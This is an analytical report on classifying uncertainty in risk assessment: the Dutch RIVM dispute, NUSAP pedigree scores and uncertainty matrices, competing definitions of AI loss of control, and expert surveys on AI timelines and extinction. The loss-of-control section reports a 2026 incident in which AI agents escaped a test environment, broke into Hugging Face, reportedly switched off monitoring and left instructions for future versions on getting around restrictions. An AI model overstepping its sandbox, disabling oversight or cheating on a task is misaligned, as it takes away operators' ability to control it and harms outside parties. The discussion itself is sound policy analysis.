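Temperature is only a stand-in for the hazards of climate change. IPCC authors drew extra embers for the speed of warming, ocean acidification and sea-level rise because average temperature captures them poorly. O'Neill and colleagues also found that the number of people at risk of hunger depends much more on how societies develop than on the level of climate change. The risk from an AI system probably also depends on its surroundings, since the same system may do more harm if anyone can download it than if a company controls access. If assessors chose a single measure of AI progress just to get a readable figure, experts who objected to the measure could be recorded as disagreeing about the danger.

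## How the Dutch environmental agency classifies uncertainty

A single published figure can also hide how little measurement lies behind it. On 20 January 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a senior statistician at the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), made this complaint about his employer in the newspaper Trouw, after years of trying to convince his superiors. He argued that RIVM's yearly report on the state of the environment contained too many results from computer models that nobody had rigorously compared with observations, mostly because detailed enough observations didn't exist. The figures therefore looked more accurate than they were. Trouw ran an interview with him on its front page under the headline "Environmental Institute Lies and Deceives".

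According to Petersen (2006), in *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science*, RIVM immediately suspended De Kwaadsteniet, denied that it had deliberately left out uncertainties and promised to publish more about them. Its environment director, Klaas van Egmond, called models "condensed knowledge". He argued that without them nobody could link a source of pollution to its effects, and that politicians have to decide about the climate many years before research is complete.

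The affair reached parliament within days. The environment minister, Jan Pronk, defended the institute and gave it more money for monitoring, in return for regular outside reviews and better communication of uncertainty. In March six parties in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, proposed that each yearly report come with either an independent audit of the figures or a public letter from RIVM's supervisory board about their quality. One member said a court had ordered RIVM to take De Kwaadsteniet back. Another warned that more second opinions would bring more uncertainty into politics, and that politicians would still have to decide.

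Van Egmond and De Kwaadsteniet disagreed about whether model results matched reality, an empirical question that the extra monitoring could help answer. They also disagreed about how much checking a figure needs before a minister relies on it, which is partly a question of values.

The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, now known as PBL, began as the environmental branch of RIVM. In December 2002 it released guidance on uncertainty for its staff, written with Utrecht University and an international team. The detailed volume, RIVM/MNP (2003), came out in October 2003. The guidance covers a whole assessment, from framing the problem and choosing whom to involve to reporting the results. Petersen, who worked at the agency and helped write the guidance, describes it as an aid to reflection and not a fixed procedure. The guidance draws on two tools, one for single numbers and one for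 whole analyses.

### Five entries for one number

The philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz thought that governments increasingly had to make "hard" decisions using science that was "irremediably 'soft'". Their notation, which Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990), in *The NUSAP Categories*, set out, gives each number five entries, whose initials spell NUSAP:

- Numeral: the number itself.
- Unit: what the number counts.
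- Spread: the range within which the true value probably lies, usually from statistics.
- Assessment: an expert's overall judgment of how reliable the number is.
- Pedigree: a rating of how people produced the number and how good their evidence was.

To score a pedigree, experts rate the number on several criteria, usually from 0 to 4, using a table that describes each score in words. One common table has four criteria. "Proxy" is how closely the quantity measured represents the quantity of interest. "Empirical basis" is the amount and directness of the data. A large sample of direct measurements scores 4, a small sample 3, figures derived from a model 2, an educated guess 1 and crude speculation 0. "Method" is how well established the procedure is, and "validation" is how thoroughly anyone has checked the result against independent measurements. The experts add up the scores and divide by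 the maximum of 16, which gives a strength between 0 and 1.

Analysts can then plot the strength of each number against its influence on the final result. If a weak number has a large influence, they know where to do more research.

A figure can have a small spread but a weak pedigree, as when a model produces a narrow range although one of its main inputs is a guess. De Kwaadsteniet accused RIVM of publishing figures much like this. Petersen finds a similar problem in the IPCC's 2001 report, which called it "likely", meaning a chance of 66 to 90%, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. That judgment combined statistics with the authors' opinion of how good the climate models were. Petersen writes that they had no separate terms for the two, so outsiders could hardly see how much the opinion had mattered.

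### The uncertainty matrix

The second tool is a table for classifying uncertainty. In *Defining Uncertainty* (2003), Walker, Harremoës and colleagues found that analysts used different words for the same kind of uncertainty and the same word for different kinds. They proposed describing each uncertainty by its location, level and nature.

*Location* means where in the analysis the uncertainty arises. It may be in the context, which is the choice of what question to ask and what to leave out. It may be in the model, because the analysts misunderstand how the system works or the software has a bug. It may also be in the inputs, which are the data on the present system and the outside forces acting on it, such as prices, or in the parameters, which are the constants in the model. The uncertainty from all of these accumulates in the outcome.

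*Level* means how much the analysts know, on a scale from complete knowledge to total ignorance. With *statistical uncertainty*, they can state probabilities or a margin of error. With *scenario uncertainty*, they can list what might happen but can't say how likely each possibility is. With *recognised ignorance*, they know they don't understand the mechanism and have little basis even for scenarios. The level affects what kind of plan makes sense. Walker and colleagues borrow a comparison between Captain Cook, who could chart a course around the world years in advance, and Lewis and Clark, who set out across the unmapped American West knowing they would meet forks in the road they couldn't predict. Governments in Lewis and Clark's position need plans that work in many situations or that they can easily change.

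*Nature* is the reason the uncertainty exists. Uncertainty is *epistemic* if it comes from imperfect knowledge, which research may improve, and *variability* if the thing itself varies. The next throw of a fair coin is an example of variability, because nobody can predict it however much they study the coin. If the coin may be bent, there is also epistemic uncertainty about how often it lands heads, which a few hundred throws would reduce. A minister deciding whether to pay for more research would want to know the difference, although Walker and colleagues concede that analysts can't always separate the two.

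The Dutch agency changed the rows somewhat. PBL's *A.1 Uncertainty location* lists them as context, data, model, expert judgment and outputs. The agency also added two columns. One rates the knowledge base as weak, fair or strong, much like a pedigree score. The other rates the *value-ladenness of choices* as small, medium or large. PBL's *A.5 Value-ladenness of choices* applies this rating to how analysts frame the problem, select data and models, and word their conclusions. If the rating is large, analysts must examine whether different choices would have changed the results.

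This column is important for separating kinds of disagreement because an analyst could otherwise fill in the whole matrix without mentioning a value judgment.

### An AI finding in both tools

No AI assessment appears to have used NUSAP or the matrix, so the following example is invented. Testers give an AI system 150 software tasks that skilled programmers have already completed, which took the programmers between one minute and 20 hours each. The testers fit a curve to the results and report that the system completes tasks of four hours half the time. (Researchers call this length the system's time horizon.)

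An expert scores the pedigree on four criteria. Proxy gets a 2 because neat test tasks represent paid programming work only moderately well. Empirical basis gets a 3 because the testers measured performance directly but on a small sample. Method gets a 2 because specialists accept the procedure but disagree about its reliability, and validation gets a 1 because the results have been checked only indirectly, if at all. The total is 8 out of 16, which gives a strength of 0.5.

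| NUSAP entry | Filled in | Mostly a matter of |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 4 | Data |
| Unit | Hours a skilled programmer needs for tasks that the system completes half the time | Definition, with a hidden value choice |
| Spread | 2 to 9 hours | Data |
| Assessment | Fairly reliable for this system on such tasks, but a poor guide to systems two years from now | Data and extrapolation |
| Pedigree | 0.5 | Data, as one expert judges them |

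The words "half the time" reflect a value choice. A company whose programmers check all the code may be content with a system that succeeds half the time. A hospital may want a 99% success rate, and by that standard the same system might manage only ten-minute tasks. Both figures could come from the same test results, and a reader of the five entries would not learn that somebody had to choose between them.

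The Dutch matrix has a separate row for that choice. The last column below is not part of the matrix, and dashes mark cells that don't really apply.

| Location | Source of uncertainty | Level | Nature | Knowledge base | Value-ladenness | Mostly a matter of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Which jobs count as software tasks | – | – | – | Medium | Definition |
| Context | Why 50% success and not 99% | – | – | – | Large | Value |
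| Data | Programmers take different times over the same task | Statistical | Variability | Fair | Small | Data |
| Model | The shape of the fitted curve | Statistical | Epistemic | Fair | Small | Data |
| Expert judgment | Whether the system does as well on ordinary work | Scenario | Epistemic | Weak | Medium | Data that nobody has collected |
| Outputs | When later systems will complete tasks of a week | Scenario | Both | Weak | Medium | Extrapolation |

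Testers could settle the question about ordinary work by trying the system on such work, so a dispute about it would be empirical even though the evidence is weak today. The four-hour finding involves extrapolation only when somebody uses it to predict what later systems will do.

The matrix has no proper place for definitions. Walker and colleagues list the definitions of variables under model structure and count ambiguities as epistemic uncertainty, which research may reduce. But the testers can't settle by experiment whether designing a web page is a software task. An official who read "epistemic" in that cell might pay for a study when the experts only needed to agree on a definition.

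### Cost and use

Walker and colleagues warn that filling in the one-page matrix can take considerable effort, because analysts must judge every location in the model separately. They advise matching the effort to the purpose. For pedigree scores, PBL estimates one to five hours per expert interview, so the interviews alone would take 10 to 50 hours for a panel of ten. Thorough uncertainty analyses can also be long to read. *Uncertainty Analysis for NOx Emissions from Dutch passenger cars in 1998* (Van Oorschot, Kraan and colleagues, 2003) has 218 pages and covers one group of pollutants from one class of vehicle in one year.

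The scores depend on who assigns them. PBL's *Strengths and limitations* says that scoring is partly subjective and that the choice of experts may bias it, and recommends clearer tables and several scorers. It also notes that the method has no quality assurance. It gives no figure for how closely scorers usually agree. In the AI example, a stricter expert who accepted all the test results but gave 1 instead of 2 for both proxy and method would lower the strength from 0.5 to about 0.38.

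The main evidence on whether the guidance helped is Petersen's own account. By 2006, the guidance was part of quality control for all the agency's projects. Petersen observed that colleagues made modelling choices more reflectively and paid more attention to uncertainty in reports. One team had used the tools to set research priorities for a model of world energy use. He expected the agency to be less vulnerable to another affair like that of 1999, but acknowledged that this remained to be seen.

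All of this concerns the people who write assessments, and Petersen doesn't report whether ministers used the additional information. Only experiments with readers could show whether ministers understood it. Petersen also doesn't claim it would always change their decisions. In the 1970s, Mediterranean countries agreed on a plan against marine pollution that relied partly on unreliable ecological simulations, and nobody discussed the uncertainties openly. Petersen thinks the countries might well have adopted the same policy after an open discussion, but that it would have been more robust, for example because they could have justified it explicitly as a precaution.

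### Disagreement between analysts

Both tools classify the uncertainty within one analysis, not disagreement between analysts. The two toxicologists who argued over the rat data could fill in identical matrices, each marking the dose-response curve as scenario uncertainty with a weak knowledge base and large value-ladenness. Their advice would still conflict, because one would use the one-hit curve and the other the multihit curve. Walker and colleagues restrict their typology to the modeller's uncertainty about the results and leave out the policymaker's uncertainty about how to value them. The retired regulator and her colleague, who both put the chance of losing control over AI at 3%, would therefore fill in every cell of it the same way.

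Defenders can reply that analysts who disagree can each fill in a matrix and compare the two. If one toxicologist marks the curve as statistical uncertainty and the other marks it as recognised ignorance, they learn that they disagree about how much is known. Walker and colleagues also want peer reviewers to apply the matrix again, in case the original team missed something. Where moral uncertainty is severe, PBL tells its analysts to involve stakeholders who see the problem differently, which should reveal some disputes about values.

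The reply works for disputes about the state of the evidence, but not when two people agree on how uncertain something is and draw opposite conclusions, as the toxicologists do. To show that disagreement, an assessor would need another column where each expert records which option they chose and why. The Red Book committee asked agencies for much the same explanation in 1983.

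## Competing definitions of loss of control

The Dutch matrix has no place for definitions, which would be a serious gap in an assessment of loss of control over AI. Legislators already write the term into laws and researchers estimate how likely loss of control is, but they mean different things by it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote a "playbook" on the subject for the research organisation Apollo Research and found no agreed definition in the AI literature. They then looked at other industries, where usage was no more consistent. In aviation the term can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot can't command a drone. In the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source.

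The AI definitions of loss of control differ mainly on whether the loss must be permanent, whether the harm must be severe, whether the AI system must act against the people overseeing it, and whether it counts if people slowly come to depend on AI until they can no longer overrule it.

### Two wordings in one report

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chairs, defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control". Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote this definition in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues keep the report's original wording in the executive summary and glossary, but in the chapter on loss of control they write that regaining control is "either extremely costly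 or impossible".

The two wordings cover most of the same cases, but not all. Suppose an AI system has spread to data centres in several countries, and governments know that cutting the power for a week would stop it. They have a clear path to regaining control, but it is extremely costly, so only the chapter's wording covers the case. Now suppose a system is running on a rented server that nobody can locate, and it will stop when the rental ends next month. Until then nobody has a clear path to regaining control, but waiting costs little, so the case fits the glossary's wording better than the chapter's.

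Unlike the glossary's wording, the chapter's wording distinguishes between recovery that is extremely costly and recovery that is impossible, which matters for emergency planning. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the chapter's wording and builds a response plan on it. Governments need ways to contain the system and then remove the threat if recovery would be extremely costly, but only preparation beforehand can help if it would be impossible.

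### Broader and narrower definitions

The EU's code of practice defines loss-of-control risks as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...". It lists possible sources of these risks, including deception and self-replication, but a risk can count without involving any of them. The definition sets no minimum duration or level of harm, although the code classes loss of control as a large-scale "systemic" risk.

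California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents," which include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The statute doesn't define loss of control.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of one definition. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on scales of severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They used economic damage as a stand-in for both.

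- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

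Stix and colleagues say that none of these boundaries is exact.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers on the subject never say what control is. They define it as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". In their account, a person or group with control must be able to set and change goals, maintain a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and have enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The people and systems they rely on must also pursue compatible goals.

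On this view, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If a town's shops rely on an ordering system that breaks down, the town has lost some control over its food supply, even though the system never acted against instructions. Control also comes in degrees, and Chin and colleagues ask who has it and at what level. A company may lose control of one project and still run its business.

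### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LB.ua's *Програма від OpenAI вирвалася з-під контролю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, dates the first attempt to leave the test environment to 9 July and the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI's staff found traces of the attack in their logs only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

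In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that observers consider the incident the first real-world loss-of-control scenario, and that its immediate consequences were limited. Whether the observers are right depends on the definition of loss of control.

| Definition | Must control be lost for good? | Must harm be severe? | Must the AI act against its overseers? | Does gradual dependence count? | Does it cover the July incident? |
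|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No clear path" (2025 edition; 2026 summary and glossary) | Not quite | No | No | Yes, as "passive" loss of control | No |
| "Extremely costly or impossible" (2026 chapter) | Not quite | In effect | Yes | No | No |
| EU code | No | Not in the definition | No | Unclear | Probably |
| SB 53 | No | Death or injury | No | Unclear | Not on the known facts |
| Apollo: Deviation | No | No | No | No | Yes |
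| Apollo: Bounded | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Apollo: Strict | Yes | Yes, up to extinction | No | No | No |
| Setting and achieving goals | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The incident fits neither wording from the 2026 edition, because the attack ended within three days and nobody has reported an extremely costly recovery. The EU code is harder to apply. OpenAI could presumably have shut its models down at any time, but for more than a week its staff didn't know they needed to. The code's wording probably covers the case, because a company can hardly claim to "reliably" stop something it hasn't noticed. The incident falls outside SB 53's entry on loss of control because no death or injury is known, though other entries in that law may apply.

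On Apollo's scale the incident looks like a Deviation, but it is less clear whether a Deviation counts as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues call all three categories degrees of loss of control, but use the term in the names of only two and warn against "crying wolf" over events that fall short of it. Under the definition by Chin and colleagues, OpenAI failed to keep its test isolated and Hugging Face failed to keep intruders out, so both lost some control, though humanity as a whole lost very little.

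### Cheating or rebelling

Commentators disagree about whether the agents acted against their overseers. On 22 July, *Scientific American* published two articles on the incident. In *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Cameron (2026) wrote that the agent "ran amok". In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quoted Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who denied this. In his view, the agent did what OpenAI had asked, and "its way out of it was to cheat, basically".

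Part of this dispute is empirical. According to unnamed sources in the LB.ua summary, the system had earlier switched off monitoring and left instructions for future versions on how to get around internal restrictions. That claim could be checked against logs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks after Woodward's remarks, discusses the incident under headings such as "misalignment" and "infrastructure tampering".

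The rest of the disagreement may be about the word "rogue". Without that word, both sides could agree that the agent had a task and pursued it in a way nobody had authorised. They might still disagree about whether a more capable system of this kind would resist people who tried to stop it, which is an extrapolation disagreement.

### The same sentence with different coverage

Gradual dependence on AI causes the most confusion. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from *passive* loss of control, in which people leave important decisions to AI systems and stop meaningfully overseeing them, because they trust the systems too much or because the decisions are too fast or complex to follow. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define the passive kind in their glossary, but their chapter covers only the active kind.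 Gruetzemacher copies his definition from that chapter but also counts overdependence on AI as "accidental" loss of control. Experts who quote the same definition may therefore be estimating different things.

Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". This reason is methodological and doesn't imply that disempowerment would be harmless.

Loss of control can also be permanent without being severe. The 2025 edition gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. According to Barrett and colleagues, most writers treat loss of control as a dangerous state that may lead to harm, but some consider it a harm in itself. Two experts who differ on this disagree about values, even if they expect the same events.

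### One expert, three answers

An invented example shows how much the definition can change an estimate. In spring 2026, an expert taking a survey estimates the probability of loss of control by 2035. The survey has three versions, each adding a condition to the previous version's definition, so every event that meets a narrower definition also meets the broader ones.

| Definition in the survey | Her answer (invented) |
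|---|---|
| Broad: an AI system acts for at least a day outside its operators' reliable direction | 60% |
| Costly: the same, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | 10% |
| Extinction: the same, and humanity dies out as a result | 1% |

Her beliefs are the same throughout. She gives a 40% chance that no such event happens, 50% that people recover from the worst event and the harm is tolerable, 9% that the worst event is permanent or does intolerable harm but humanity survives, and 1% that humanity dies out.

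If three experts with exactly her beliefs each receive a different version, a report that doesn't distinguish between the versions could give estimates of loss of control ranging from 1% to 60%. A reader would think the experts disagree deeply, although they don't disagree at all.

Different definitions can just as easily hide disagreement. A second, more worried expert would answer 90%, 40% and 10% to the three versions. If she answers the version about extinction and the first expert answers the one about costly recovery, both will say 10% and the report will record agreement, even though her estimate for extinction is ten times the first expert's.

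News also affects the three answers differently. Suppose the July attack meets the broad definition. The first expert's estimate under that definition rises from 60% to 100%, because the event has now happened. If she knew only that some such event had occurred, her estimate for a costly one would rise from 10% to about 17% (10 divided by 60), and for extinction from 1% to 1.7%. She also knows that this attack ended within days, so she may raise them by less. A newspaper could truthfully report that her estimate for loss of control had risen by 40 percentage points, even though her estimate for extinction had hardly changed.

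### The February finding after July

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". They used evidence published before December 2025, and newer models carried out the July attack, so the attack can't show that the conclusion was wrong at the time. But it raises the question of whether the same conclusion would have been justified in August.

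Under both of their wordings, Bengio and colleagues could still say that the July attack was not a loss of control, since people regained control without extreme cost. But some of their evidence that AI systems could not yet cause one had become weaker. They had written that systems could not operate autonomously for long enough, and that when models undermined oversight in the laboratory, they typically failed in basic ways or testers caught them. In July, agents kept up an attack on a real company for about three days, and OpenAI took about five more to trace it to its own models. Three days is still far short of lasting independence, but it is closer to the capabilities the chapter describes.

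Under the EU code's definition, the sentence probably could not be defended after July. A literal reading makes it doubtful even before then, because the 2025 edition describes an early chatbot that occasionally threatened its users without anyone directing it to. Chin and colleagues would reject the sentence for any year, because they think the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. The finding offers little guidance on gradual dependence, since the chapter doesn't cover it.

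The first edition had made a stronger claim, that existing systems were "not capable of undermining human control". Taken literally, that would now be false, because agents that escape an isolated test undermine somebody's control. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) treats behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss of control, not as an instance of it. It dates from the same month as the attack and already calls such behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

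*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, but it examines only cases in which the system seeks power. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses. They stress that the label is not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory, and for the most dangerous behaviours, Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers can responsibly run a realistic enough test. The July incident accidentally provided some of that realism, but it belongs in such a review only if the agents sought power and not just a better score.

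### One definition or several

The strongest reason for a single definition is that it would make estimates comparable, as the invented survey suggests. Stix and colleagues add that without a workable definition, officials may miss early warnings or raise false alarms, and false alarms would make people more sceptical of the real risk. A legal duty to report loss of control also needs clear limits, because a company has to know which events to report and a regulator has to be able to show that the company failed to report one.

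A badly drafted definition can be worse than none. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control, among other incidents. The bill's definition of loss of control includes any case in which an AI system "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that covers a customer-service chatbot writing a poem, so the department could put the likelihood at 100% on the basis of trivial cases like this.

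Whoever chooses the definition may also be choosing which harms are worth preventing. Gruetzemacher prefers a narrow one because he thinks catastrophic events need different treatment and more urgency. This makes sense for an emergency planner, but if legislators copied it into a reporting law, a company whose agents attacked another firm for three days might have nothing to report. Chin and colleagues care about whether people can still get what they need, such as a reliable food supply, and a definition limited to AI systems that don't follow instructions would leave much of that out. Gruetzemacher and Chin and colleagues could agree on a definition and still disagree about where governments should spend money. A single definition would then make their disagreement about values look technical, and the concerns it left out would lose priority without a debate.

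Defining several named degrees of loss of control avoids some of this. Legislators could require companies to report every Deviation and reserve emergency powers for Bounded loss of control, and experts could give a separate probability for each, but someone still has to set the thresholds. The economic threshold that Stix and colleagues borrowed comes from the United States, and damage below it could ruin a small country. A scale for international use would also need an entry for gradual dependence, which may never produce a distinct event to report.

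## Surveys on when AI will match human workers

Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked machine-learning researchers when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do. It randomly assigns respondents to different wordings of the question, and the groups' answers differ by decades. Random assignment should give each group much the same mix of beliefs, so disagreement between camps of experts shouldn't explain the gap.

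### Who answered

For the first round, AI Impacts and its collaborators contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2017 paper on that round, reports 352 responses, a response rate of 21%. The 2022 round drew on the same two conferences, and the later rounds drew on six conferences and journals, so the rounds aren't exactly comparable.

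The newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

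Critics worry that low response rates bias the surveys. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 round, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had been less likely to open the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also raised the possibility of a bias towards alarm. AI Impacts compared response rates across groups of researchers in 2023 and found most of them similar. But this check can only use public information about people who didn't reply, such as where they work, which seldom includes their opinion of AI risk. AI Impacts adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at the surveyed venues.

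### From answers to a date

AI Impacts asks each researcher for a forecast in one of two forms, called fixed-years and fixed-probabilities in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In the fixed-years form, the researcher gives the probability that machines will have reached the goal in, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities form, the researcher gives the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

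Each respondent supplies three points on a graph of probability against time. Analysts fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to those points. They then average everybody's curves, and the published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three researchers put the chance by 2045 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50% and the published date is 2045. Three researchers who all said 50% would produce the same date, so readers can't tell from the date alone whether the experts agree.

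Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgment. The fitting matters most for distant dates. People who answer in the fixed-years form give no probability for anything more than about 50 years ahead, so if the average reaches 50% in 90 years, that date depends partly on the shape of the fitted curves. Assessors extrapolated in the same way from the rat data when they followed a curve down to doses that nobody had tested. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, which misrepresents a researcher who thinks machines may never match human workers.

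The two forms of the question give different results, although they should agree. In the 2016 round, researchers asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 50% gave a median answer of 40 years. If the other group held the same beliefs, half of its members should have put the chance within 40 years at 50% or more, making its median 50%, but the median was 30%. AI Impacts pools the answers to both forms in its published dates, which averages out the difference without explaining it.

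### Every task and every occupation

The description of the goal has the larger effect. Some researchers forecast "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year when the averaged probability reaches 50%.

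| Answers from | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The researchers' answers put full automation 56 to 105 years after high-level machine intelligence, but it should come no later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation might even come a little earlier, because some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. Laws or customs that might keep people in their jobs don't explain the gap, because respondents were asked to consider only what is feasible and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

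The questions respondents answered before forecasting full automation may explain part of the gap. They estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a machine attempting that occupation will probably give a later date than someone who has read only the words "every task".

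Respondents may also have understood the two goals differently. To some, a "task" may be something short and well defined, such as translating a page, while an "occupation" may include taking responsibility for a patient or calming down a customer. If so, they answered two different questions, and the gap is conceptual. But if they would accept on reflection that calming down a customer is also a task, their answers were unstable. An interviewer could find out by asking the same person both questions and then asking why the answers differ. AI Impacts put the questions to different people, so its data can't separate the two explanations. According to Portfolio, the 2024 report calls the reason for such a large gap unclear and suggests that the definitions and the form of the questions both contribute.

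The gap looks smaller in probabilities than in years. In the 2023 round, the group that forecast every task gave a 50% chance by 2047. The group that forecast every occupation gave a 10% chance by 2037, so its probability for 2047 must have been between 10% and 50%. The groups therefore differed by less than 40 percentage points for that year. That is still a large difference, but when probability rises slowly over time, it can correspond to a gap of 69 years.

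An older survey also suggests that respondents don't follow definitions closely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on answers from 2019, used a much easier goal, which required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The researchers' 50% date was 2060, almost the same as the 2061 and 2059 that AI Impacts found for all tasks. This is weak evidence because the sample and the year were different, but the last 10% of tasks should include the hardest ones, so leaving them out should have made some difference to the date. Perhaps many respondents gave a date for their own rough idea of "human-level AI".

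### Four wordings of the extinction question

In 2023 AI Impacts also varied the wording of its question about the worst outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports these results:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
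| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes such an outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 results "full of contradictions". Some of the differences are not contradictory. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy noted that the second wording has a deadline and the first doesn't, so answers to the second should be lower. The same commenter had first suggested that some people may believe severe disempowerment is good. Such a person could consistently give a higher probability in the first row than in the last. That difference would reflect a value judgment, since the last row is about how bad the outcome is and the first is only about whether it happens.

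The third row shows a real inconsistency. If humanity dies out because people can't control AI, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so the third outcome can't be more likely than the first. Yet its median and mean estimates were both higher. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine, just as thinking of the last job to be automated may have made full automation harder to imagine.

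Changes between rounds are similarly easy to misread. The median answer to the first wording doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next.

The 2024 round also offers limited evidence of disagreement about values. Across three question wordings combined, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of them gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance but didn't choose a slower pace. Some may value the benefits more highly. Others may doubt that a slower pace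 would reduce the risk, which would be an extrapolation disagreement. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Different goals under one name

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, vary even more in their definitions. The forecasting site Metaculus runs two popular questions. One is about "weakly general AI", a single system that passes four tests, including a school mathematics exam, a video game and a conversation in which it passes for human. In July 2026, forecasters expected such a system in August 2028. The other is about the "first general AI system", which must also assemble a model car from its instructions and pass a harder conversation test. Forecasters expected this system in October 2032.

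Neither goal requires a machine to do anyone's job, let alone every job. The same person could consistently expect weakly general AI in 2028, the first general system in 2032 and high-level machine intelligence in 2042. A newspaper that presented these dates as competing forecasts for AGI might report a disagreement that does not exist.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks about a more demanding milestone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, who answer monthly surveys. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the arrival of AGI, defined as systems that outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If the two medians are treated as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by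 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%). Without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, the 50% date would be later than 2050.

The institute's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2042 aren't directly comparable. The institute's goal is easier because it leaves out plumbers and surgeons, but harder because a machine must do better than about 90% of professionals, not just an ordinary worker. The two surveys also asked different forecasters to predict different things. The institute's panel estimated the chance that most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, which depends on how the panelists will use the word.

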